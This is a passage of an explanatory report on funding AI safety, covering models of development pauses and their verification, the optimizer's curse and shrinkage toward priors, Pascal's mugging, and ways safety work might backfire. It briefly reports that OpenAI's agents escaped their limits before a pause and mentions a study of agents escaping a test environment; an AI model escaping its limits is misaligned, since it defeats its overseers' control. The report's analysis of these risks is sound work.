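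In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan derives a break-even test for one more month of delay:

(safety knowledge gained in the month) × (danger still ahead) > (danger of standing still for the month)

A 12-month pause at the start, with research computing power moved to safety, lowers the risk from 75 to 15 percent, and no later pause does better. At the start, a month of ordinary safety research removes about 8 percent of all later danger, and the current model is not very dangerous to keep running. By month 16, the model in use is itself dangerous and little development remains, so a pause does net harm. Month 9 becomes the best time to start only if stronger models make safety research three times as productive and half of the early knowledge becomes useless.

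A funder should support slowing AI development soon if lessons from weak systems carry over to strong ones. If they don't, the funder may do better to prepare governments and companies to pause later.

The best delay also differs between people. By Bostrom's reasoning, the old, the sick and the poor should prefer an earlier launch than the young and healthy. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, who at 58 is older than most people alive, should lean towards speed on that reasoning, but he calls the paper's support for acceleration abhorrent under present circumstances and worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65.

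### How much depends on safety research

Gan's results depend on safety research working well. Gan asks whether a regulator can promise both a limit on monthly risk and a delay of at most a year, which is roughly how long a rival would need to catch up. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would carry 57 times the permitted risk, so researchers would have to halve that risk almost six times. With all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, for a total of 17 months. The regulator has 30 months, the original 18 plus the year's delay. If safety research were less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could keep both promises.

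Gan offers a plan that needs 69 percent of the assumed productivity. Under this plan, the company does only safety research for a year, then follows the original development path while putting all its spare computing power into safety. This leaves a risk of 8 percent, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of services.

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan finds that slowing capability research adds risk if safety research has less than about a sixth of the assumed productivity, because people spend longer exposed to each model and learn little in that time. As the last section explained, nobody has measured this productivity. Anyone who thinks safety research achieves almost nothing therefore can't justify a slowdown by the research it allows, and would need another reason, such as giving governments time to agree on a lasting cap.

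### Would less careful developers take over?

If careful developers stop, others may carry on and reach dangerous systems first. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models this objection with a leading country and a rival six months behind. In the model, 81 percent of the rival's initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader. When the leader stops, fewer ideas are left to spread as the gap closes, so the rival needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. Gan calculated the 81 percent from the AI Futures Project's guesses about how long catching up would take.

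On these assumptions, the leader can pause alone for a year. If it spends the year on safety research, the worldwide chance of catastrophe falls from 80 to 29 percent, nearly as low as the 27 percent it would be if both countries paused for a year. But this assumes that the first country to finish can also protect everyone from the other country's AI. If it can't, the leader's pause only lowers the risk from 99 to 94 percent.

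A badly designed slowdown can increase the worldwide risk. If only the leading country is considered, Gan's limit on monthly risk lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent. With a rival country racing, the same limit raises the worldwide chance from 80 to 97 percent, because it slows the leader late, when both countries have very dangerous systems. Requiring minimum shares of computing power for safety and for customers spreads the delay over the whole period, and in one version lowers the worldwide risk to 41 percent.

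The leader can also gain time by protecting its ideas. If the ideas spread half as fast, the rival needs almost 15 months to catch up, and a pause of that length lowers the worldwide risk to 18 percent instead of 29. Chip restrictions that halve the growth of the rival's research capacity add only 1.3 months. Gan doesn't estimate what either measure would cost, but the foundation could pay for security research.

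### Would stored-up computing power make progress sudden?

Chip factories keep making chips while AI developers pause. When development resumes, the developers have more computing power than before, so they may make faster progress than they would have without the pause.

Gan's assumptions show how large this effect could be. Computing power doubles every six months, so it quadruples in a year, and that doubles the speed of research. If the company pauses for the first 12 months and then returns to full speed, development that would have taken 18 months takes about 11. The company therefore finishes only about five months late rather than 12, and people have less time to react at each stage.

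Keeping limits in place after a pause ends would preserve more of the delay. A company that has waited a year can match its original pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and it can spend the rest on safety. But that is also when it would be most tempted to use all of its computing power for research. An advocate who asks for a pause without addressing the restart may get less than half of the delay they expect. Gan assumes that a pause wouldn't change the growth of computing power, but a long one might discourage companies from buying chips, which would weaken the effect.

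### Could anyone verify an agreement?

If two countries agree to pause AI development, each can gain by secretly continuing it. Rivals have reached such agreements before, including the nuclear arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union. In a paper on agreements, Gan asks how good the inspections have to be.

In the main example, each country gets 2.5 units of benefit if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one cheats while the other stays paused, the cheater gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. If inspectors catch the cheating in time, the other country resumes development and both get 1.0. Inspections can deter cheating even with only a 32 percent chance of catching it in time, because the cheater's expected benefit is then 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, just under the 2.5 it would get by pausing.

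Detecting a violation only helps if it leaves time to respond, and that time shrinks as computing power accumulates. At the start of the pause, a rival that cheats needs 12 months to overtake the leader. After a year it needs 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. Inspectors therefore have to find violations faster, which raises the cost of inspections until it exceeds what a country gains from the agreement.

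| Version of the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Never starts |
| A country needs two months to respond | 10.9 |
| Both countries also do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The rival has as much computing power as the leader | Never starts |

Gan chose the benefits and costs for illustration, so the dates aren't forecasts. The model also leaves out false alarms, and a cheat who faces a 32 percent chance of detection still escapes 68 percent of the time. The result also depends on how dangerous a race would be, because the danger that makes an agreement attractive can make it harder to enforce. If racing carries the 80 percent risk in Gan's scenario, the leader would rather keep waiting than answer a violation, so nobody believes its threat to resume.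 The agreement then becomes possible only after six months, once safety research has made a race less deadly, and it fails after ten months.

The AI Futures Project proposes a five-year pause by the United States and China from 2035 to 2040, much longer than anything in the table. The pause would need cheaper inspections or a growing benefit from cooperation.

A foundation could, for example, fund better inspection technology. In the same scenario, extending a joint pause from 12 months to 24 lowers the risk from 27 to 7 percent, again assuming that the first country to finish can protect everyone. If a $10 million grant raised the chance of that extension by 0.1 percentage points (an invented figure), it would reduce the risk by two basis points, at $5 million per basis point. If each country's systems stay dangerous until that country has finished, the risk is 79 percent even with the 24-month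 pause.

### What have companies accepted so far?

In 2026, OpenAI paused work for two weeks and Anthropic for several weeks, which shows that some companies will accept a delay without waiting for their rivals. If a two-week pause delayed advanced AI by the full two weeks, it would have to lower the risk by about 1.5 basis points to leave people now alive no worse off. The actual delay was probably shorter, and the required reduction smaller, because other developers kept working and each pause covered only part of one company's work.

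Customers would lose more from a longer slowdown. Extra computing power for safety has to come from them or from capability research. In his paper on frontier compute, Gan explains that taking it from research hurts customers twice, by delaying both better models and the computing power that the company can give customers once the research is finished. In the main version of the model, taking the power directly from customers hurts them less, provided they can use all of the power freed later. The reverse is true for a company that already uses more than about 64 percent of its computing power for research. According to Anthropic's accounts for 2026, at least 73 percent of its spending on computing power is for uses other than serving paying customers, so slowing research may hurt its customers less.

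Gan reports that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for slower progress, which he said could provide a year or two for research and testing. In Gan's scenario, the leading country could slow down alone for the first year but would need an agreement for the second, and in the main example the agreement fails before the second year ends. A single company has less time to spare than a country if its closest competitor is only weeks behind.

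Support for slowing down is therefore more common than a commitment to slow down alone. The employees' July statement leaves the decision to slow down for later, and OpenAI's September pause, like its earlier one, came only after its agents had escaped their limits. Nobody has yet tested whether a leading company would stop for a year while its own systems appeared to be under control.

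## Why is the highest estimate usually too high?

The foundation's estimates for campaigns, research and containment all depend on guessed inputs. Even if each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, the foundation should expect the option with the highest estimate to achieve less than estimated. That option usually ranks first partly because it is good and partly because its analyst made an error in its favour.

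Smith and Winkler (2006) named this problem in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their simplest case, three options are equally good, and the errors in the estimates are independent and normally distributed with the same standard deviation. The highest estimate is then too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average. If each option lowered the risk by 1 basis point and the errors had a standard deviation of 1 basis point (invented figures), the highest estimate would average 1.85 basis points. With 30 equally good options, the overestimate is about two standard deviations, according to a textbook that Muehlhauser (2011) quotes in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

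The overestimate is smaller when the options differ in true value, because the best one is then more likely to have the highest estimate. If each of the three options is one standard deviation better than the next, the funder picks the best one 73 percent of the time and overestimates its choice by 0.54 standard deviations on average. If the gaps are two standard deviations, those figures become 92 percent and 0.21.

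The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that choosing the option with the highest estimate need not be a mistake. If all the estimates are equally uncertain and the options looked equally promising beforehand, that option is still the best bet. The harm comes when the funder uses the inflated number for something else, such as deciding whether AI safety is a better cause than fighting malaria.

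But some of the foundation's estimates are more uncertain than others, which can lead it to choose the wrong option. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the forum user titotal (2026) simulated a choice among 30 charities whose true effects all came from the same distribution, with a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars. The errors in the estimates had a standard deviation of 50 lives for half the charities and 200 for the other half. The highest estimate belonged to one of the more uncertain charities 93 percent of the time, and that charity was usually the wrong choice. A funder who ignored the more uncertain half saved nearly twice as many lives as one who picked the highest estimate overall. But titotal had made the two halves equally good on average, so the result doesn't show that speculative projects are generally worse.

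### Pulling an estimate towards a prior

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat an estimate as evidence about an option's value and combine it with a prior, which describes how good such options usually are. The prior has a mean and a standard deviation of its own. The formula is

revised estimate = *α* × estimate + (1 − *α*) × prior mean

*α* = 1 ÷ (1 + (standard deviation of the error ÷ standard deviation of the prior)<sup>2</sup>)

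The weight *α* runs from 0 to 1. A very precise estimate gets a weight near 1 and hardly changes. If the error is as widely spread as the prior, the weight is 0.5, so the revised estimate falls halfway between the original estimate and the prior mean. This adjustment is called shrinkage.

In an invented example, the foundation expects any proposal to lower the risk by 1 basis point, with a standard deviation of 1 basis point. Its analysts then estimate how much each of three proposals would lower the risk.

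| Option | Estimate (basis points) | Standard deviation of the error | Weight *α* | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | 4 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3 |
| Awareness-raising | 3 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4 |
| Research | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 |

Research now ranks above containment. Containment's original estimate was twice as high, but it was so rough that the foundation learned little from it. The new gap of 0.2 basis points is close to a tie, because each revised estimate still has a standard deviation of between 0.7 and 0.95 basis points.

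The amount of shrinkage depends on the ratio of the estimate's standard deviation to the prior's, so an uncertain estimate need not shrink much if the prior is also wide. A treaty might achieve nothing or a great deal, so the foundation could reasonably use a wider prior for containment than for the other options. With a prior standard deviation of 3, containment's weight rises to 0.5 and its revised estimate to 2.5, well ahead of the rest.

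When estimates differ by orders of magnitude, analysts can apply the formula to the logarithms of the estimates. If the errors vary as much as the true values on that scale, the factor of about 6,000 between the best and worst programmes in the Center for AI Safety's QARY results shrinks to about 77.

### Karnofsky's case against literal estimates

Karnofsky applied this reasoning to charity in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). His formula is the same, although he never mentions the optimizer's curse by name, as Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) points out. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, worked out the mathematics for him.

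In one of Karnofsky's examples, you can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but you also make a wild guess that giving $1,000 to medical research would save two lives. If you took the guess literally, you would let the child drown and donate the money. Karnofsky also worries that if donors fund whatever has the highest estimate, however shaky, a charity does best by claiming a large effect and disclosing little that might lower the estimate.

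Karnofsky's model for a better method is BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers by treating each one as though it already had ten reviews at the site's average of 3.66 stars. A beer with a single five-star review therefore scores 3.78, while one with a hundred five-star reviews scores 4.88. A charity has no equivalent of the number of reviews, so the donor has to judge how large the error in an estimate might be.

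He puts more trust in a conclusion that several unrelated arguments support. Suppose the foundation obtained nine independent estimates for containment, each as rough as the one in the table, and they averaged 4. The standard deviation of the error in that average would be 1 instead of 3, and the revised estimate would be 2.5. The error would not shrink this much if all nine analysts had borrowed the same guess about how governments behave.

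### Who chooses the prior?

The strongest objection to shrinkage is that somebody has to choose the prior, and this choice can decide the result. BeerAdvocate gave no formal reason for adding ten average reviews instead of one or a hundred. Karnofsky believes the site once added more, and that little-known beers overtook mainstream ones at the top of the list when it cut the number.

The foundation's ranking is just as sensitive. In the next table, the estimates and their errors are the same as in the example, and only the standard deviation of the prior shared by all three options changes.

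| Standard deviation of the prior | Containment | Awareness-raising | Research | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 | Research |
| 2 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 | Awareness-raising |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.9 | Containment |

Any of the three options can rank first, depending on how much the foundation thinks such options usually differ. The ranking also depends on the prior mean. In the first row, containment's estimate would have to rise from 4 to 6 basis points to match research, but raising its prior mean from 1 to 1.3 would put it ahead.

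David Barry, commenting on Karnofsky's essay, showed the same effect for health charities. He started from an estimate of $100 per life saved and assumed it described a programme in the top 5 percent. A typical charity would then save a life for $260 if the middle 95 percent of charities differ by a factor of ten, and for $4,500 if they differ by a factor of 10,000. A donor who believes charities differ by the larger factor should be much more suspicious of the $100 estimate.

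Karnofsky accepts that priors are hard to justify. For example, it isn't clear whether the prior for a deworming charity should be based on other deworming charities, all health charities or everything people do to help others. He thinks a formula that leaves out most of what he knows is worse than his intuition, though he concedes that relying on intuition can be an excuse for believing what one wants. A prior is even harder to justify for a foundation comparing AI safety grants, because nobody has ever seen the true effect of a grant on the risk of an AI catastrophe, whereas Karnofsky had years of experience with charities that turned out less impressive than they looked.

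Correcting for the curse is harder when one error affects several estimates. If the foundation's figure for the total risk is too high, it may inflate all three estimates without changing which is highest. An analyst who treats such errors as independent will correct too much. titotal, who favours correcting for the curse, admits that the extra guesses involved could make the final estimates worse.

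GiveWell doesn't explicitly correct for the curse, according to titotal, but it does discount weak evidence. For example, it multiplies the estimated benefit of deworming by 0.13 because that estimate depends almost entirely on follow-ups to one experiment. titotal suspects this isn't enough, because GiveWell seems to adjust each programme separately, without allowing for having picked the top programmes from a longer list.

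None of this makes the unadjusted estimates safer. Taking an estimate literally amounts to using an infinitely wide prior, under which a grant that prevents half of all extinction risk is as plausible as one that prevents a millionth of it, and nobody believes that. The foundation can instead try several priors that its staff would defend. The choice of prior doesn't matter if the same option ranks first under all of them, but in the table the top option changes, so the estimates don't settle which option is best.

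### When the argument itself is wrong

Shrinkage corrects for errors whose likely size the analyst can guess. But an argument may also be wrong altogether, because of a false theory, a model that omits something important or a slip in the arithmetic. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) shows that such flaws can badly distort estimates of very small probabilities.

Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the event that the argument is sound. The symbol ¬*A* means that it is unsound, and a vertical bar means "given". Then

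*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* | *A*) × *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* | ¬*A*) × *P*(¬*A*)

A safety report supplies only *P*(*X* | *A*), the risk if its own argument is sound. In their example, a report puts the risk at one in a billion. Readers think there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed and, if it is, one chance in a thousand of catastrophe. The total is

10<sup>−9</sup> × 0.999 + 10<sup>−3</sup> × 10<sup>−3</sup> ≈ 10<sup>−6</sup>

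This is a thousand times the reported risk, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of a mistake.

One in a thousand is probably too small an allowance for error. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that leading journals do. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Even the paper that named the optimizer's curse gave the overestimate for three options one standard deviation apart as 0.22 standard deviations, when the correct value is 0.54. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) attributes the mistake to a simulation error that a consultant spotted.

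Physicists made a more consequential mistake about a particle collider in the United States. In their report, they estimated the risk that it would turn the Earth into an exotic form of matter at less than two in a billion per year. They relied partly on the fact that similar natural collisions had not destroyed the Earth. But people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived, so this was weaker evidence than it seemed. Max Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out the flaw after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate was even lower, less than one in a trillion.

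A company that promises a very safe AI system faces the same difficulty. Price's suggested limit is one in 10 million. If the company's safety argument has a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of catastrophe given a flaw has to be below one in 10,000. With a second, independent argument of the same quality, the chance that both are flawed falls to one in a million, and even a 10 percent chance of catastrophe in that case would meet the limit. Ord and colleagues praise a later study of the Large Hadron Collider for layering its arguments this way, with each one there in case the one before it fails.

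The same correction lowers very high probabilities. Someone who calculates a 98 percent chance of disaster, but sees a 10 percent chance that the argument is flawed and a 20 percent risk of disaster if it is (invented figures), should say 90 percent. Ord and colleagues expect little change to moderate probabilities, perhaps from 10 percent to 10.001 percent, but that assumes the argument has a very small chance of being wrong. Arguments about AI are much more likely to be wrong. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that Carlsmith's chain of six statements, which gave 5.1 percent, is badly misconceived. The corrected estimate is 3.9 percent if the risk in that case would be 1 percent, and 9.6 percent if it would be 20 percent.

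### Tiny chances of enormous stakes

Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but Ord and colleagues reply that holding on to it seems just as likely to, so the tiny chances cancel. They don't cancel in Pascal's mugging, a puzzle that Yudkowsky described in 2007 and Bostrom turned into a philosophical dialogue in 2009. In one version, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to harm an unimaginable number of people if you refuse. He is almost certainly lying. But if you give his story one chance in 10<sup>20</sup> and he threatens to kill 10<sup>30</sup> people (invented figures), paying him saves ten billion lives in expectation, and he can increase that number by threatening more people.

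Karnofsky's answer is to shrink estimates toward the prior, and to shrink rough estimates more. If value is measured in units where the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and someone claims that an action is worth *X* with an error whose standard deviation is also *X*, the revised value is *X* / (*X*<sup>2</sup> + 1). A claim of 10 is then worth about 0.1, and a claim of 1,000 only about 0.001, so the mugger makes his offer less attractive by promising more. An ad hoc discount can be far too small. A donor who assumes a 99.99 percent chance that a claim of one million is worthless still values it at 100, while the formula gives about a millionth.

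This solution depends on the error growing with the size of the claim, and on a normal prior, which gives extreme values almost no probability. Toby Ord objected in the comments that neither a normal nor a log-normal prior is right for this case. If a few ways of helping are thousands of times better than the rest, a donor with Karnofsky's prior would dismiss them as well as the muggers' claims.

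In a 2015 Vox article, written after an effective altruism conference at Google, the journalist Dylan Matthews accused AI safety donors of falling for the mugging. *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)* (2021) reproduces the answer he says people commonly gave him, that even a "very, very, very small likelihood" of reducing AI risk outweighs global poverty because 10<sup>52</sup> future people are at stake. Matthews, who called the probabilities made up, asked how anyone could know whether giving $1,000 lowers the risk by 10<sup>−17</sup> or by something like 10<sup>−66</sup>. With that many lives at stake, the gift saves 10<sup>35</sup> lives in expectation in the first case and practically none in the second.

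Slate Star Codex answered that 10<sup>−66</sup> is never a believable probability. It is smaller than the chance that a tornado, a meteorite and a terrorist bomb all strike the same two-time lottery winner in a given second. In *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* (2015), Ryan Carey accused Matthews of mistaking deep uncertainty for deep scepticism, arguing that someone who has no idea whether AI is dangerous should put the probability closer to 50 percent than to zero. Price likewise replied that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny."

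That reply is correct about the probability of catastrophe, which Carlsmith and many surveyed researchers put at several percent. Matthews was asking about the much smaller probability that one donor's money prevents it. When a commenter asked Carey whether anyone had a credible chance of changing the outcome, he said that question was harder. He listed donations, meetings with governments and a popular book, but admitted that these didn't yet amount to a way to make AI safe.

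Small chances of making a difference are common in ordinary life. Carey quotes Rob Wiblin's estimate that a volunteer has between one chance in 100,000 and one in 10 million of swinging an American presidential election, yet people don't usually call volunteering a Pascal's mugging. If the risk of catastrophe is 1 percent, the doubling rule from Hazem's calculator gives the foundation's $10 million about one chance in 400,000 of preventing it, which is within Wiblin's range. Jones's curve gives one in 900 million. On either assumption, a person who donates $1,000 has a chance 10,000 times smaller. But 10,000 such donors together have the same chance as the foundation, so a small individual chance doesn't mean the money is wasted.

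To check whether an argument has the form Matthews attacked, a funder can leave future generations out of the calculation. If only the eight billion people now alive count, the foundation's grant saves 20,000 lives in expectation under the doubling rule, while the same money would save about 2,000 through the best global health charities. The case for research then doesn't need 10<sup>52</sup> future people. Under Jones's curve, the grant saves only about nine lives, so it beats global health only if enormous numbers of future people count, and Matthews's charge would be fair. Both estimates for the grant assume that it can't make a catastrophe more likely, which is in doubt for some interventions.

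## What if an intervention could make things worse?

The estimates for campaigns and research mostly treated a failed project as wasted money. Some projects could also raise the risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project has a 60 percent chance of gaining 3 units of safety and a 40 percent chance of losing 4. Its expected value is

0.60 × 3 − 0.40 × 4 = +0.2

If five percentage points of probability move from the good outcome to the bad one, it becomes

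0.55 × 3 − 0.45 × 4 = −0.15

and the foundation would be paying to make a catastrophe more likely. Nobody can reliably tell a 60 percent chance from a 55 percent chance for something that has never happened. If failure merely wasted the money, the same change would lower the estimate from 1.8 to 1.65, which would rarely affect a decision.

The estimate is fragile because it is a small difference between two much larger numbers, 1.8 and 1.6. A project that gains *G* with probability *p* and otherwise loses *L* breaks even when

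*p* = *L* / (*G* + *L*)

which is 57 percent here. An error in the size of the harm matters just as much, since a loss of 4.5 units instead of 4 would leave nothing. A bigger grant doesn't help if it increases the harm along with the benefit. Information helps a great deal, however. If the foundation could learn in advance which outcome it would get, it would pay only for the good one and expect 1.8 units. Perfect information is therefore worth 1.6 units, eight times as much as the project itself.

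### Bringing the danger forward

Campaigns and research could both do harm by speeding up AI development. Suppose, using invented figures, that the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent and that a year's delay would cut it by a tenth, or 100 basis points. Each day that a project brings dangerous AI forward would then add about 0.27 basis points of risk.

To convince people that AI could end civilisation, a campaigner has to convince them that it will be extremely powerful. Some of them may see a business opportunity and found an AI company or invest in one. On these figures, a campaign that lowers the risk by one basis point by influencing legislators does more harm than good if it also brings dangerous AI forward by four days.

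This mechanism is plausible but still a conjecture. To confirm it, researchers would have to find founders and investors who would not have entered the field without a warning. The effect is probably smaller now than when few people had heard of powerful AI, because an investor in 2026 hardly needs a campaign to learn about it. Researchers could test part of the mechanism cheaply by showing a video to a random half of a sample and asking everyone whether they would like to work for an AI company or buy its shares, as well as whether they support a law.

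Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend, provides a better-documented example. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that this work makes AI a more attractive product and so speeds up the development of artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that outperforms people at virtually any mental task. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the answers people prefer. Paul Christiano began developing this method in the mid-2010s. Earlier chatbots were often offensive, but the method made ChatGPT polite enough for users, governments and the media to welcome it. ChatGPT's success then helped start a heavily funded race towards ASI.

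Nielsen would be worried even if alignment research gave developers complete control of their systems. "It is not control that fundamentally matters: it's the power conferred," he writes. A superintelligent system with enough knowledge of biology to cure diseases could also design a plague. Its developer may train it to refuse dangerous requests, but armies and criminals can build or modify systems to comply with them. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an openly available model far more helpful for producing pandemic agents. Nielsen believes that many people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have made extinction, or something similarly bad, more likely, though he desperately hopes he is wrong.

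Nielsen also considers an objection to his argument. People in 5,000 BCE would have expected ruin if asked to imagine individuals with a thousand times as much destructive power, yet laws and institutions improved. He accepts this but thinks it foolish to assume that institutions will improve fast enough this time.

The history of ChatGPT shows that safety work can help to sell a product, but not how much it brought the AI race forward. If another method would have made chatbots acceptable six months later, training on human feedback brought the race forward by about six months at most.

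We can roughly estimate how much safety research would have to speed up AI development to cancel its own benefits. Under the doubling rule and the invented costs used earlier, a $10 million research grant lowers a 10 percent risk by about a quarter of a basis point. Bringing dangerous AI forward by one day would cancel that. At the same price, the field's 15,000 researcher-years would cost $3 billion, the same as 300 such grants. If each grant had brought dangerous AI forward by a day, together they would have brought it forward by about ten months. Someone who thinks the total effect is larger than that, and that the next grant will be typical, should not fund it.

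But grants differ in how much they speed up AI development. A method that makes chatbots more pleasant probably does so more than a study of how AI agents escaped from a test environment. Nielsen suggests asking whether a project makes AI companies more central and powerful, or strengthens governance and defences elsewhere in society. He thinks the second kind of project is nearly always the better way to contribute, although he doesn't claim to know a complete strategy that would succeed.

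### Work that suits the wrong kind of AI

A project can also reduce the risk from one kind of AI while adding to the risk from another. This problem arises in *Back of the envelope calculations around the singularity* (2010), which compares a "clean" world, where theory can capture intelligence, with a "messy" one, where the AI itself has to work partly by experiment.

For each world, the author multiplied four guesses: the chances that AI arrives, that it would otherwise kill everyone, that people manage to build safeguards, and that current work makes the difference. This gave current work about a 7 percent chance of saving humanity in the clean world and 3 percent in the messy one. Multiplied by the chance of each world (20 percent for the clean one and 60 percent for the messy one), these come to 1.4 and 1.8 percent.

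These totals leave out the harm that a group promoting clean AI could do by discouraging safety work on messy AI. On these figures, the group would do more harm than good if it raised the risk in the messy world by more than about 2.3 percentage points (1.4 ÷ 0.6). Safety work on messy AI seemed unlikely to do any harm in the clean world, which made it look like the better choice. When readers criticised the numbers, the author replied that they could all be much smaller and that the point was the interference between the two worlds.

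One commenter argued that research on the wrong kind of AI could still provide ideas for the right kind. The harm in this example comes mainly from discouraging other work, and a funder can back one approach without doing that. A modern version of the mistake might be a law that required every company to use the same safety method, even if a better one were found.

### Postponing the failure

A containment measure can do harm too, for instance when a pause lets less careful developers take the lead. But there is also an argument that safety measures do harm by working for a while. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, describe a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk. It would help her to climb higher without preventing the fall, so anyone who gives it to her may turn a few broken bones into a death. They think AI safety measures may be like the chalk.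 Their argument has four premises:

- A safety failure is certain to happen, where a failure means an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
- If you expect the first failure to involve a more powerful AI, you should also expect a worse outcome overall.
- With safety measures, the expected power of AI at its first failure is higher than without them.
- If you expect an action to make things worse, you shouldn't take it.

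It follows that people should not make AI safer. Cappelen and his co-authors present this as a puzzle, in which anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is wrong. They don't object to sterilising surgical instruments, because that doesn't obviously make them more dangerous over time.

The argument depends on the premise that AI is certain to fail. If it is, a safety measure can only postpone the failure, and a later failure involves a stronger system. If failure is not certain, the measure may also lower the chance that it ever happens. Cappelen and colleagues defend their premise by pointing out that safety depends on fallible people and equipment. As AI grows more powerful, safety has to come closer to perfection, and even a brief lapse could be disastrous. These are good reasons to expect that AI will eventually cause an accident that kills 10,000 people, but they don't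 make extinction certain. Cappelen and colleagues themselves say that complete confidence in an AI Armageddon would be unwise, since a superintelligent system might ignore people much as people ignore ants.

The best reply is that safety measures can lower the chance of the worst failure, even if they also postpone the first failure. In an example with invented figures, AI passes through a weak stage and then a strong one. Without a safety measure, the chance of a disaster in the weak stage is 50 percent. The risk of extinction in the strong stage is 5 percent if people have learned from an earlier disaster and 10 percent if no disaster occurred, so the overall risk of extinction is 7.5 percent.

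Suppose a safety measure prevents every disaster in the weak stage, so nobody learns from one. If it has no effect on strong systems, the risk of extinction rises to 10 percent. If it also cuts the risk from strong systems by 40 percent, the overall risk falls to 6 percent. A cut of a quarter leaves the overall risk unchanged. The outcome again depends on whether methods that work on weak systems also work on strong ones.

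Cappelen and his co-authors doubt that people can apply the lessons of one AI failure fast enough to prevent others. If they are right, early failures are less useful and their own argument is weaker, because an early failure is better than a late one only if it changes what people do next. If people learn nothing from an early disaster, they reach the strong stage with the same 10 percent risk and have suffered the disaster as well.

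The argument is most worrying for quick fixes that make a current model behave well but would not work on a stronger one. It doesn't count against capping the power of AI systems, because a cap stops the climb. The philosophers mention bans on some research and restrictions on hardware as policies that might follow from their view. They also accept that some measures both prevent falls and soften them. Handles fixed to the rock, for example, would make the climber less likely to fall, and she could grab them to slow herself if she slipped.

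### Simple and complex cluelessness

An analyst can add all of these mechanisms to a model, but every action also has effects that nobody can trace. This creates a problem philosophers call cluelessness, which means being unable to say, even roughly, whether an action's total consequences are good or bad in expectation.

Greaves's *Cluelessness* (2016) starts with simple cases, which she thinks are harmless. If you help an old woman across the road, you delay other people by a few seconds. That changes who meets whom and which children they conceive, and everything those children do has further effects. These effects don't die away, and they probably don't cancel out, because the sum of many independent gains and losses tends to move further from zero as their number grows. So you can't know whether helping her will turn out for the best.

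Helping someone could lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but it is equally plausible that not helping them would. Greaves argues that you should give these two possibilities equal probability, so they don't affect the difference in expected value between helping and not helping. You can then decide whether to help based on the effects you can foresee.

Complex cases lack this symmetry because there are reasons to think one option has systematically better long-run effects, reasons to think it has worse ones, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that hands out bed nets against malaria. Saving children affects population size, and there are serious arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few. It would be a mistake to treat these arguments as equally strong just because the debate is unresolved.

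AI safety research looks like a complex case. It might prevent accidents, but it might also make dangerous systems arrive sooner, and these effects work in such different ways that we can't assume they cancel out. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that even the simple cases are more troubling than she believes.

### Options that cannot be ranked

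If the evidence doesn't narrow the chance of success to a single number, one response is to use every probability consistent with the evidence. Suppose that range is 50 to 70 percent for the project described at the start, which gains 3 units if it succeeds and loses 4 if it fails. The foundation could instead make a small grant that is certain to gain 0.1 units. All these numbers are invented.

| Chance that the project succeeds | Expected value of the project | Value of the small grant | Better option |
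|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.5 | 0.1 | Small grant |
| 60% | +0.2 | 0.1 | Project |
| 70% | +0.9 | 0.1 | Project |

In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) defends a rule for such cases called maximality, under which you prefer one option to another only if it has the higher expected value on every probability in the set. Neither option does here, so the foundation may choose either. This differs from a tie, which any small improvement would break. Doubling the small grant's value to 0.2 would still leave the options unranked, and the grant would have to gain more than 0.9 in value to be preferred. The rule excludes doing nothing, because the small grant is better than nothing whatever the project's chance of success.

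Mogensen uses the rule to argue that a donor who wants only to do the most good need not prefer the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets, to Make-A-Wish, which spends about $7,500 on each treat for a seriously ill child. Even a tiny change in the risk of human extinction could outweigh the lives the nets save, and nobody knows which donation would lower that risk. Efforts to spread awareness of the dangers of AI target extinction directly, but Mogensen thinks we lack good evidence that they work.

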